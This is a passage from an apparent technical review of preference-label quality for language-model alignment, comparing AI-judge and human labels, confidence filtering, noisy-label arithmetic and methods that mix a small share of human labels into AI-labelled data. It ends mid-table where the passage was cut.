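Some of the paper's other comparisons with "human" labels use UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, so they compare one AI judge with another rather than with people. A better additional test used Reddit users' votes on answers to questions about baking, engineering, philosophy and academic life. Weighted AI labels beat the users' votes in all eight comparisons, averaging 56.6% against 53.9%. Unweighted labels from a differently trained AI judge reached 55.8%, so weighting can explain only a small part of that lead.

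### Why a small judge could match its teachers

Averaging may explain how a judge trained on human labels could produce training data as good as those labels while matching only 63–69% of them. If the annotators' errors are partly random, a judge trained on thousands of their labels learns what they tend to prefer rather than their individual mistakes. Its labels can then be more accurate than theirs on pairs where one response is clearly better, which are the pairs a confidence filter keeps.

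The AI labels in these experiments therefore come indirectly from human preferences. The judge for the combined pairs learned from about 21,000 human labels, which a developer would still have to buy. The results may not hold for a judge that works from a prompt alone. Tao and Li tried GPT-4 with a prompt, and the OPT-1.3B policy trained on its labels did worse than the one trained on labels from OPT-125M.

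This kind of judge also does poorly at labelling new responses from the policy during training, a weakness that doesn't show up on fixed datasets. When Afzali and colleagues used it this way, the policy reached only 55.1% on dialogue, against 85.3% with a dedicated reward model. Weighting by confidence did not help, as the unweighted version reached 56.3%. The policy's new responses differ from the ones the judge had learned to compare, and its confidence apparently did not indicate how reliable its labels were on them.

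### Doubts about the scores

Neither study had human raters compare the finished policies. For dialogue, Afzali and colleagues used a gold reward model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project. AI models had automatically filtered most of its training pairs, so it may share some preferences with an AI judge. The second evaluator, GPT-4, is itself an AI judge. It also favoured weighted AI labels in 11 of the 12 comparisons where the other labels were actually human.

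In one of the paper's own examples, the weighted policy fails to shorten the post it is meant to summarise. A Reddit user writes about 60 words on a partner who broke their trust, and the policy's summary is about as long. It addresses the author as "you" and ends by asking for suggestions. The starting model's summary is a third shorter and covers the same points, but the paper presents the longer one as an improvement, with a gold reward of 5.3. A length-corrected comparison, like the one Lee and colleagues made, would show how much of the weighted policy's advantage comes from longer answers like this.

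Another problem is that the fine-tuning data changed with the labels. Before DPO, each policy went through ordinary fine-tuning on the responses that its own labels marked as better. DPO then started from that fine-tuned model, and the main score appears to count wins over it. If so, the policies were compared with different models, and bad labels could produce a model that was easier to beat.

As a baseline, Afzali and colleagues rebuilt Tao and Li's judge, and their version matched the human labels on only about 52% of the combined pairs, barely better than guessing. Policies trained on its labels still did slightly better on average than those trained on human labels, with 68.1% against 67.3% across four Qwen policies and 61.2% against 59.9% across four OPT policies. Similarly, in Galatolo and Beloucif's experiment with IPO, policies trained on random labels often came out ahead. When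 policies trained on nearly uninformative labels do as well as those trained on human labels, a tie between filtered AI labels and human labels is weak evidence that the filtered labels are good.

A direct comparison avoids the problem of different opponents. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gold reward model scored the weighted policy's answer above the human-label policy's on more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets tested. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the filtered policy, so the evidence for plain filtering is weaker than for weighting. Nearly all the results also come from a single training run per policy.

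### Human and AI checks in Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people were still needed even with much stronger AI judges. The researchers started with a reward model trained on a small, clean set of pairs and added pairs from a public pool with unreliable labels. A group of AI judges decided which new pairs to keep in one version, and people decided in another. They measured the reward models' average benchmark score and trained no policies in this comparison.

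Checking by AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while checking by people raised it by 2.3. Including similar human-labelled pairs in the AI judges' prompts gave a score 0.9 points higher than leaving them out.

The human labels' apparent advantage depends on how the annotators worked. In a second experiment, annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

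| What the annotators had | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and on what to look for | 1.1 |
| Also a full protocol with search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets before this labelling differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided people is therefore hard to distinguish from zero or from the AI judges' 0.1-point gain. People were much better than AI judges only when they had time, tools and help from AI. Most of the "human labels" in other experiments come from crowdworkers who saw only the conversation and the responses, so matching those labels is a much easier standard to meet.

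Human guidance kept its advantage over eight rounds of collecting and checking preference pairs. The reward model ended at 72.2 with no checks, 74.2 with a filter that used only AI judges and a reward model, and 79.0 with human guidance as well. If the human-guided result stands in for human-labelled data, the automatic filter closed 29% of the gap.

Reversing the rejected labels and adding those pairs to the training data gained another 4 points with human guidance, but only 0.3 without it. People found the reason for this difference by checking samples of pairs that the filters had kept and pairs whose labels the filters had reversed.

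| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older reward models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models together | 86% | 92% |

With the older reward models, 40 of every 100 reversed labels were wrong by human judgment, compared with only 8 of every 100 with the project's own two models. Adding the gold reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, to the best model raised agreement on both kinds of label. Combining the two older models did no better than using one of them alone, which scored 72% and 61%. The two may have made similar mistakes.

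The 86% agreement on kept pairs is higher than people usually reach with each other, which suggests that the filter removed many pairs that people would disagree on.

### Whether human labels gain from filtering too

Comparing filtered AI labels with unfiltered human labels favours the AI labels. If filtering also improves human labels, a tie understates how well human labels can perform.

The evidence from real annotators is modest. Huang and colleagues used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons by 227 people who also recorded how confident they were. They dropped the comparisons with the lowest confidence and trained Llama 3 8B on the rest with DPO. They tested the resulting model on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's.

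| Training on human labels | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, ties removed | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident comparisons also removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Labels chosen and weighted by annotator reliability | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Plain filtering lowered one score and raised the other two slightly. The researchers' own reliability-based method, in the last row, did better on all three measures. It also dropped more pairs, classing 29% as ties, against 12% for a simple majority. The study included no random subset of the same size to test the effect of dropping those pairs, and the weighting itself added only about a point on each measure.

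Lin and colleagues report larger benefits from filtering HH-RLHF's human labels by reward difference. On three base models, reinforcement learning produced policies that GPT-4 judged better after filtering. They also report that filtering improved the reward models' "calibrated accuracy", but this is less persuasive because they calculate it from the reward model's own score differences. A model trained on clear-cut pairs may produce larger differences without ranking more pairs correctly.

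Filtering looks most effective in *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), but the annotators there were simulated. The careful choices of the 400 users came from a reward model, and the careless ones came from coin flips. Each user labelled 50 pairs in which one response came from a stronger model. Careful users pick the stronger model's response more often, so the filter ranks users by how often they do so and keeps the top 80%. In four tests, this raised the DPO policy's win rate over its starting model by 1 to 6 points.

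In the simulation's control, both responses came from the same model, so the filter had no basis for identifying careless users and in effect dropped users at random. The win rate stayed at 59%, while a filter told which users were careless reached 67%. The gains elsewhere therefore probably came from the choice of users, not the smaller dataset. However, all the carelessness was random by design. Real users who share a preference for long or flattering answers would pass this filter if the stronger model wrote such answers more often.

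### The two-by-two design

A fair experiment would train policies on four sets of labels: all human labels, filtered human labels, all AI labels and filtered AI labels. Tao and Li's results happen to cover all four.

| | All pairs | Filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.63 | 4.78 |
| AI labels | 4.84 | 4.78 |

The two filtered results are the same because they come from a single policy. The filter kept only the pairs on which the human and AI labels matched, so the labels on those pairs are identical. The filter therefore also uses an AI judge to check the human labels, and it raised their score by 0.15. A random subset of human labels with the same number of pairs scored 4.57, so selecting pairs by agreement rather than at random raised the score by 0.21. These differences are small compared with the variation between random splits, but they suggest that the filter improved results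 for human labels at least as much as for AI labels.

In a real test, the two filtered policies would differ, and the experimenter would have to choose which human-labelled pairs to keep. Keeping the pairs that the AI filter chose isolates the effect of the labels. Using the best filter for each source, while keeping the same fraction of pairs from each, shows which data to buy. Either way, all four policies should start from the same fine-tuned model, unlike those of Afzali and colleagues. The test also needs a random subset for each kind of label.

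| Study | All human | Filtered human | All AI | Filtered AI | Random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Li | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Human labels |
| Afzali and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Human labels, for reward models |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cai and Li | Simulated | Simulated | No | No | In effect, one test |

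*Skywork-Reward-V2* doesn't fit the table because its human and AI judges mostly checked existing labels. Only Tao and Li report results for all four cells. Their filter needs a human label for every pair, so a developer who wants to avoid buying human labels couldn't use it.

Afzali and colleagues did not train policies on human labels for only the 14,900 or so pairs that their filter kept. HH-RLHF already has those labels, so they would only need to train one more policy for each model. If human labels on those pairs gave clearly better policies than the AI labels did, the near-tie between the filtered AI labels and the full set of human labels would be due to the choice of pairs, and the AI labels would still be worse. If the two did equally well, the AI judge would be good enough on the pairs where it is confident, and a developer could save human labels for the rest.

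## How the number of pairs changes the answer

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, policies trained on about 14,900 filtered AI labels roughly matched policies trained on 70,781 human ones. Either each filtered pair helped as much as several human-labelled pairs, or the policies trained on human labels had stopped improving long before 70,000 pairs. More pairs can make up for worse labels, and simple statistics gives the number needed.

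### What random errors cost

Take a group of pairs that each have a short and a long answer. Count a label as +1 if it favours the short answer and −1 if it favours the long one. If people prefer the short answer in 60% of these pairs, correct labels average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Call this average $m$. Now flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. The average becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,m - \varepsilon\, m = (1-2\varepsilon)\,m$$

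With a quarter of the labels flipped, the preference that training has to detect is half as large. The chance error in the average of $n$ labels is still about $1/\sqrt{n}$, because each label is still +1 or −1. Detecting a preference half as large with the same certainty requires halving the chance error, which takes four times as many pairs. In general, $n$ pairs with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ are worth

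$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

clean pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a bound of the same form for alignment training. To guarantee the same quality of policy, their method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs with flipped labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean ones. The proof covers a simplified policy in which only the last layer changes. It also assumes that the developer knows the error rate and uses a corrected loss. For each pair, this loss subtracts part of what the opposite label would have contributed, so that the flips cancel out on average.

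Ordinary DPO has no such correction and can do worse. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews on 10,000 pairs, where each label had a 40% chance of being flipped. By the formula, these pairs are worth only 400 clean ones. The corrected method still reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO with clean labels, while ordinary DPO with the flipped labels reached 0.88. Writing positive reviews is easy, so 400 clean pairs may well be enough.

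The formula overestimates the value of noisy labels when people nearly all agree, because clean labels then vary very little and the flips add most of the noise. If 90% of clean labels favour the same kind of answer, flipping a quarter of the labels makes the set worth about 11% as many clean labels, not the 25% the formula gives.

The formula may be too pessimistic for AI judges, because their mistakes fall mostly on close pairs. In Tao and Li's experiment, the AI judge disagreed with 39.4% of human labels. By the formula, 100 labels with that error rate would be worth fewer than five error-free ones. Flipping labels at random at that rate lowered the policy's score considerably, but the judge's own errors did not.

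### When a filter pays

Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI labels, a quarter of them wrong at random. They are worth 10,000 × 0.5² = 2,500 clean pairs. A filter keeps the best 4,000, with 10% errors, and these are worth 4,000 × 0.8² = 2,560. The filter has removed 2,100 of the 2,500 wrong labels, but the improvement in accuracy barely makes up for the lost pairs. If the 4,000 pairs had been picked at random, they would be worth only 1,000. A set of 10,000 human labels with 15% errors is worth 4,900.

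If $f$ is the kept fraction and $\varepsilon_f$ is the error rate among the kept labels, filtering pays when

$$f\,(1-2\varepsilon_f)^2 > (1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

For a judge that mislabels 25% of pairs, the right-hand side is 0.25. A filter that keeps 40% of the pairs must reduce the error rate to below about 10.5% to help, and one that keeps less than 25% can't help even if every remaining label is correct. Stricter filters can help when the judge is worse. If it mislabels 36% of pairs, the right-hand side is only 0.08, and a filter that keeps 30% of the pairs helps as long as fewer than a quarter of the kept labels are wrong.

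The table shows the formula's results for the invented accuracy curve used earlier, in which the judge's labels range from 95% correct in the most confident fifth to 53% in the least confident.

| Labels used | Pairs | Accuracy | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 75.0% | 2,500 |
| Top 80% | 8,000 | 80.5% | 2,977 |
| Top 60% | 6,000 | 85.7% | 3,053 |
| Top 40% | 4,000 | 90.5% | 2,624 |
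| Top 20% | 2,000 | 95.0% | 1,620 |
| All, weighted by confidence | 10,000 | 75.0% | 3,385 |

The best of these cut-offs increases the number of effective pairs by 22%, but stricter ones lose that gain. Weighting does better than all of them, because the weight Afzali and colleagues use is ideal if the judge's probabilities are accurate. This fits their finding that weighting outperformed filtering. But an 11% advantage in effective pairs would barely change a win rate, so it can't explain the 12-point lead they found for Qwen on helpfulness.

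None of these options matches the human labels, which are worth 4,900 clean pairs, but AI labels are cheap and the developer can buy more. With 25,000 AI labels, the same filter, keeping 40%, would leave 10,000 pairs worth 6,400 clean ones, compared with 6,250 for the full unfiltered set. When errors are random and labels are cheap, the main benefit of this filter is a shorter training run.

### The floor set by systematic error

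This changes if some of the judge's errors are systematic. Liu and colleagues describe AI labels as replacing the probability that people prefer a response with the probability that the judge prefers it. Unlimited AI labels would therefore give a perfect estimate of the judge's preferences rather than people's.

A simple model adds the two kinds of error together:

$$\text{squared error} = \frac{c}{B} + \frac{c}{n(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

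The first term is the systematic error, which does not depend on $n$. The second is the random error, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the task. The systematic error is written as $c/B$ so that $B$ is the upper limit on how many clean pairs any quantity of these labels can be worth.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $B$ is 4,900, a quarter of the AI labels are wrong at random, and human labels have 15% random errors and no systematic ones. The number of AI labels needed to match the human labels then rises very steeply as the number of human labels grows.

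| Human labels | AI labels needed to match them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 5,000 | 19,600 |
| 9,000 | 176,400 |
| 10,000 or more | No number is enough |

As pairs are added, both kinds of label would improve the policy quickly at first and then more slowly. With AI labels, performance would level off at the point that 10,000 human labels reach, while with human labels it would keep rising. A large number of AI labels therefore beats a small number of human ones until the number of human labels passes a threshold that depends only on the judge's systematic error and the annotators' random error.

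If people make more random errors than the judge, the better source of labels can also change as the number of pairs grows, even when both sources label the same number. With 30% random errors for people, 20% for the judge and the same $B$, AI labels do better up to about 17,000 pairs, and human labels do better after that. If people share a bias that the developer doesn't want, such as favouring attractive charts, adding more human labels can't bring the error below a certain level either.

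A confidence filter can push these two terms in opposite directions because it removes random errors but may increase the share of systematic ones. In the earlier example, wrong labels favouring the longer answer rose from 8% to 20%. If the top-60% filter in the table also raises the systematic term by half, then with the figures above it helps a developer who starts with fewer than about 7,100 AI-labelled pairs and harms one who starts with more, as developers usually do.

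### Learning curves from experiments

The first version of the PaLM 2 paper *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compares how reward models improve with more AI or human labels. The researchers trained the models on random subsets of the Reddit summary pairs, with one type of label or the other, and tested them on held-out human labels. With only 128 AI labels, the reward model matched the held-out labels about 60% of the time. With 5,000, roughly a twentieth of the full set, it was almost as accurate as with all of them. Accuracy followed a similar curve when the models were trained on human labels, but it kept rising slowly.

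A floor would produce this pattern, but so would the test, because its held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Reward-model accuracy also did not predict policy quality on this task.

Lee and colleagues suggest spending money on a larger judge instead of more labels. The formula supports this if agreement with people is a fair measure of accuracy and the errors are random. The largest PaLM 2 model agrees with people 78.0% of the time and the smallest 62.7%, so under those assumptions one label from the largest is worth about five from the smallest.

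Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, provide figures for checking the formula. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets, varying the number of pairs and flipping some of the labels at random. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, each doubling of the data improved accuracy by 2.4–4.7% on average, depending on the model. Flipping 30% of the labels should reduce the data's worth to 16%, equivalent to halving the data 2.6 times, so accuracy should fall by about 6–12%. It actually fell by 6–15%, which is good agreement for such a rough calculation. Errors already in the dataset don't affect the comparison, because the extra flips multiply the data's worth by 0.16 whatever the original error rate.

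However, Shen and colleagues found that larger training sets often brought no improvement on RewardBench, which tests reward models on a range of tasks, and sometimes did harm. They report that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, so the content of the pairs could matter more than their number.

The most detailed recent study is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on subsets of them. For each of 128 new prompts, they then took the response that a small model scored highest among up to 8,192 candidates and looked up its score from the gold model. The best score they could reach with $M$ training pairs followed

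$$\text{gain in gold reward} \approx a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. This is very slow growth. Between 600 and 300,000 pairs, every doubling brings only 10–13% of the total improvement over that range. The paper's explanation is that optimizing a reward is much like picking the best of many random candidates. The best of a million draws from a bell curve is, on average, only 1.5 times as far above the mean as the best of a thousand.

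For the smallest reward model, the curve fitted only slightly better than one in which each doubling of the number of pairs adds the same gain (an $R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990, where 1 is a perfect fit), so the exact shape is uncertain. A curve in which the gain is proportional to the number of pairs fitted far worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.571. The gain still grew slowly when Aouad and colleagues added random errors that flipped 33.6% of the labels, mostly on close pairs.

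If this law holds for human and AI labels, differences in label quality matter less than you would expect from the effective numbers of pairs. In the worked example, 10,000 human labels are equivalent to 4,900 clean pairs and 10,000 AI labels to 2,500. The human figure is about double the AI figure, and one doubling gives roughly a ninth of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Filtering the AI labels at the best cut-off raises their figure from 2,500 to 3,053, which would add only about 3–4% of that improvement.

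But the study didn't include systematic labelling errors, human labels or trained policies. It also increased the number of pairs by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each prompt. The smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the distance a policy should move from its starting model grows with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of training pairs. Using the same penalty for moving away with 4,000 filtered pairs and 10,000 unfiltered pairs could therefore favour one of the two sets. The effect is probably small here, since the logarithms differ by only about 10%.

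At a much larger scale, *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared checked and unchecked labels on an early version of its dataset. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the one trained on the small seed set. Adding checked pairs kept raising the score, with the largest gain in the stage that added the most data. After only 290,000 checked pairs, an 8-billion-parameter reward model outscored the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

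Random errors probably don't explain the flat curve. Even if 30% of the unchecked labels were wrong at random, the 12 million pairs would be as useful as 1.9 million clean ones. The reward model hadn't reached its limit either, since checked pairs still improved it. The remaining explanations are systematic errors in the labels or pairs that add little information. The checking relied on human-verified labels throughout, so the rising curve isn't evidence that a filter using only AI would work.

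There is little evidence on policies trained with filtered AI labels beyond the experiments by Afzali and colleagues. Their judges matched human labels 63–69% of the time, so by the formula a filter could keep as few as 7–15% of the pairs before it was certain to do harm. Strict filters did work in their experiments, but performance fell sharply when too few pairs were left, and the best cut-off varied between datasets. Tightening the filter from the top 40% to the top 30% raised the win rate in four of six tests, by 0.9 to 3.8 points, and lowered it in the other two, by 0.5 and 1.5 points.

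Most of the gain came only once filtering kept fewer than 50% of the pairs. The formula doesn't explain this, because removing the labels closest to random guesses should help from the start. Some of the pattern could be chance.

### Equal pairs, equal cost and equal human effort

Whether human or AI labels work better depends on what the comparison holds equal. The earlier assumptions still apply: people make random errors on 15% of pairs, the AI judge does on 25%, and AI labels can be worth at most 4,900 clean pairs in total.

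If the developer trains on 10,000 pairs from either source, human labels are worth 4,900 clean pairs and unfiltered AI labels about 1,700. Labelling 25,000 pairs with AI and keeping the best 10,000 raises the AI figure to about 2,800, assuming the filter doesn't make the systematic error worse. Comparing equal numbers of training pairs is right if training time or the supply of prompts is the main limit.

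**Equal cost.** A human label costs one dollar in the table and an AI label costs one cent, in line with Lambert's estimates for 2026. These prices slightly favour the human labels and exclude the cost of training and of generating the responses.

| Budget (dollars) | Human labels | Worth in clean pairs | AI labels | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 490 | 100,000 | 4,100 |
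| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,900 | 1 million | 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 | 10 million | 4,900 |

AI labels are worth eight times as much as human labels on the smallest budget, but only a tenth as much on the largest. The break-even point is about $10,000. It is proportional to the price of a human label, so it would be about $100,000 with specialists who charge $10 per label. A less biased judge would also raise the break-even point, because doubling the ceiling for AI labels doubles the number of human labels needed to pass it. Filtering makes little difference to this table because the AI labels have already reached their ceiling on all but the smallest budget.

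A more expensive human label can be better value. If search engines and other tools cut an annotator's random errors from 15% to 5%, each label is worth 0.81 of a clean pair instead of 0.49, which justifies paying up to 65% more for it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports much bigger gains from annotators with such tools, which suggests that the real difference may be larger.

**Equal human effort.** A developer who already has some human labels can train the policy on them directly or use them to train a judge, which then labels many more pairs for the policy. Afzali and colleagues compared the two approaches as they varied the share of a fixed pool of pairs that had human labels. Training a judge and weighting its labels by confidence gave the better policy at every share tested. With human labels on just 20% of the pool, this policy had a win rate of 70.3%, against 69.7% for one trained on human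 labels for the entire pool. The 0.6-point difference is too small to mean much, but the judge-based approach matched the fully human-labelled one with a fifth of the human effort.

The saving is limited because the judge learns from a finite number of human labels. If it gets something wrong about people's preferences, it will make the same mistake on every similar pair. Random errors in its training data can thus become systematic errors in its labels. Labelling more pairs with the same judge won't remove these errors, but training it on more human labels can.

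## What a small share of human labels adds

Human labels show which response in a pair people prefer, information that removing a wrong AI label doesn't provide. A developer who can't afford human labels for a whole dataset may still be able to pay for a tenth of it. How much those labels help depends on which pairs people label and how training uses the labels.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

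*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) combines filtering, flipping and human labelling in one cycle. GPT-4o first labels every pair of responses, using a prompt that describes the task and what makes a response good. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and use it to score the same responses. For each pair, they subtract the score of the response GPT-4o rejected from the score of the one it chose, then sort the pairs by the difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the patterns in the other labels, and a large negative one means that it contradicts them. A difference near zero means that the reward model rates the two responses about equally.

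The sorted differences form a curve with two sharp bends, which set the cut-offs. Suppose the upper bend is at +3. Pairs above +3 keep their AI labels, and pairs below −3 have theirs flipped without any human check. People label pairs in order from −3 upward until that round's budget runs out. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The cut-off for AI labels starts strict and loosens over later rounds. The cycle runs on a random quarter of the dataset, and the last reward model labels the rest.

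With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF dataset (about 9,700 labels), accuracy on held-out pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the TL;DR dataset of Reddit summaries (about 6,500 labels), it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. All the human labels were in one quarter of each dataset, so people labelled about as many pairs in that quarter as GPT-4o had got wrong there.

Human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy far less than targeted ones. When humans labelled 6% of the pairs, the gain from targeted labels was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on summaries, so random labels must have added only about 1 and 2 points, respectively. Gains of roughly this size are expected, because GPT-4o is already right on three quarters of the pairs, so replacing 6% of its labels at random corrects only about 1.5% of them.

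Xu and colleagues also ran the cycle without human labels, starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini. After five rounds, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries. With human labels, it reached 87.7% and 83.7%. The reward model had learned about human preferences only from the judge, so repeated filtering could make the labels more consistent but bring them only slightly closer to those preferences.

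Human labels didn't help much on their own either. Without the repetition and the strict cut-off for AI labels, accuracy after five rounds was just 75.8% and 76.0%. This may be why Lee and colleagues gained nothing by adding AI labels to human ones, since simply mixing the labels doesn't give more weight to the more reliable source.

### What served as the human labels

An accuracy near 90% should raise suspicion, because Lee and colleagues' reward models matched held-out human labels only 72–79% of the time, even after training on human labels. *RLTHF* altered its "human" labels before using them as the ground truth throughout. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label it contradicted, which was 25% of them on HH-RLHF and 20% on summaries.

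The labels were altered because annotators' mistakes would otherwise collect among the doubtful pairs, which the method sends to people, and because someone with only 6% as much labelling to do might be more careful than the original annotators were. But this makes the task easier. A reward model can, by construction, predict the altered labels, so a second reward model can get much closer to them than to real human labels. Real annotators would also be least reliable on the close pairs.

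The researchers then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's answers with the starting model's.

| Training labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF* | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as altered | 55.7% | 60.2% |
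| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The targeted method outperformed every alternative, including full human labelling. However, the original human labels beat GPT-4o's by only 1.8 and 0.2 points, so there was hardly a gap to close. Flipping the human labels that a reward model contradicted added 4.7 points on HH-RLHF, more than replacing GPT-4o's labels with human ones did. Some of the method's advantage therefore probably comes from a reward model smoothing out the labels, whoever made them. To separate this effect from that of the human labels, the researchers would have to train a policy on labels from a reward model trained only on GPT-4o's labels.

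The result with GPT-4o mini is more encouraging. Its labels gave a 56.4% win rate on summaries, and the full cycle raised this to 62.4%, matching the result from GPT-4o.

### Predicting where a human label is worth buying

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda and colleagues choose a whole mix of human and AI labels rather than judging pairs one by one. They predict how well a reward model trained on a given mix would perform, then pick the mix with the best prediction. They tested the reward models directly and through best-of-N selection (returning the highest-scoring of N answers). Ding, Gao and colleagues point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) that these tests don't show whether the gains carry over to policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The gains may not carry over, since the best-of-1024 results in AlpacaFarm were badly misleading.

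Ding and colleagues did train policies. They look for the judge's mistakes by asking three other models about the same pairs. If the judge gives the first response a probability $p$ of being preferred and the other models give it $\mu$ on average, the judge's expected squared error is

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

A pair to which the judge gives $p = 0.5$ scores 0.25 regardless of the others' average. If the judge gives 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the score is 0.57, so people see this pair, where the judge may be confidently wrong, before the one where it is undecided. A confidence filter would have kept the judge's label on the 0.9 pair because the judge was confident.

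With human labels for 20% of pairs, the method closed 75–86% of the gap between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on correct labels. Choosing which pairs to label by the judge's uncertainty closed 40–49%. This supports the concern that a judge's uncertainty is a poor guide to its errors, though the people were synthetic, each a written persona with generated preferences. The score also measured how well the policy predicted a persona's choices between fixed responses, and the method can't find mistakes that the other three models share with the judge.

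In a small blind test of written answers, 13 raters ranked four policies. The policy with 20% human labels had almost the same average rank as the one with full labels (2.30 against 2.31) but came first less often (27% against 38%).

### Correcting the loss instead of the labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, leave the wrong AI labels where they are. They estimate how much those labels distort the training loss, then subtract the distortion:

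$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j^{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(\ell_i^{\text{AI}} - \ell_i^{\text{human}}\big)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{AI}}$ is a pair's DPO loss with its AI label, and $\ell^{\text{human}}$ is its loss with the human label. The first sum covers the $N$ pairs with only AI labels, and the second covers $n$ other pairs with both. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if all the responses come from the same source.

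Suppose each pair has a long and a short answer, and the judge picks the long one in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge picks the long answer 72% of the time and people pick it 42% of the time. One candidate policy gives the long answer a 73% chance of winning, and another gives the short answer a 73% chance. As with the South African pair, the loss on a 73% prediction is 0.31 when the label agrees with it and 1.31 when it doesn't.

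| Average loss | Policy favouring long answers | Policy favouring short answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels, 10,000 pairs | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| AI labels, 500 pairs | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| Human labels, same 500 pairs | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Corrected | 0.91 | 0.71 |

On AI labels alone, training would move towards long answers, because the policy that favours them has a loss of 0.61, compared with 1.01 for the other policy. For the policy that favours long answers, the average difference between the AI and human losses is 0.59 − 0.89 = −0.30, and subtracting this raises its loss from 0.61 to 0.91. The correction lowers the other policy's loss from 1.01 to 0.71, so training now moves towards short answers.

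The human labels alone would have given the same ranking, with losses of 0.89 and 0.73. The AI labels add only a small adjustment for chance. The judge chose the long answer slightly more often in the 500 pairs than in the 10,000, which suggests that the smaller sample happened to contain slightly better long answers.

How much the AI labels add depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If people split evenly on a kind of pair, and a label counts as 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one, a human label has a variance of 0.25. If the judge's disagreements with people fall equally in both directions, the difference between the two labels has a variance equal to the disagreement rate. At 10% disagreement, that variance is 0.10, so each human label gives as much precision as 2.5 human labels would alone. At 25%, the variance is 0.25 and the AI labels add no precision. Giving them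 half weight would still bring a gain of about a third, which is modest for a judge with typical agreement.

Xia and colleagues derive an error bound that behaves similarly. The part due to the human labels shrinks as $n$ grows and as disagreement falls, and the error still shrinks when the judge has a persistent bias.

The weights matter when the human-labelled responses come from a different source than the new ones, such as an older public dataset. Suppose pairs with answers of very unequal length make up 60% of the new data but only 20% of the human-labelled data, and the judge is wrong on 30% of these pairs and 10% of the others. An unweighted average over the human-labelled pairs gives an error rate of 14%, but the judge's error rate on the new pairs is 22%. Weighting each unequal-length pair by 3 (0.6/0.2) and every other pair by 0.5 (0.4/0.8) corrects the estimate to 22%.

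Xia and colleagues base the weight on how probable each response is under the two sources, and estimate it with a classifier trained to tell the sources apart. On summaries, weighting raised the win rate by about half a point, which is within the margin of error. Weighting can't help with kinds of response that are missing from the human-labelled pairs.

### How close the correction comes to clean labels

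To test the correction, Xia and colleagues built a known bias into each judge. The judges favoured the first response on film reviews, longer answers on summaries, and text resembling their own on dialogue. A fifth of the labels were clean, but none of these came directly from people. A gold reward model supplied them for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for the other two tasks.

| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels | Corrected | All clean labels | Gap closed |
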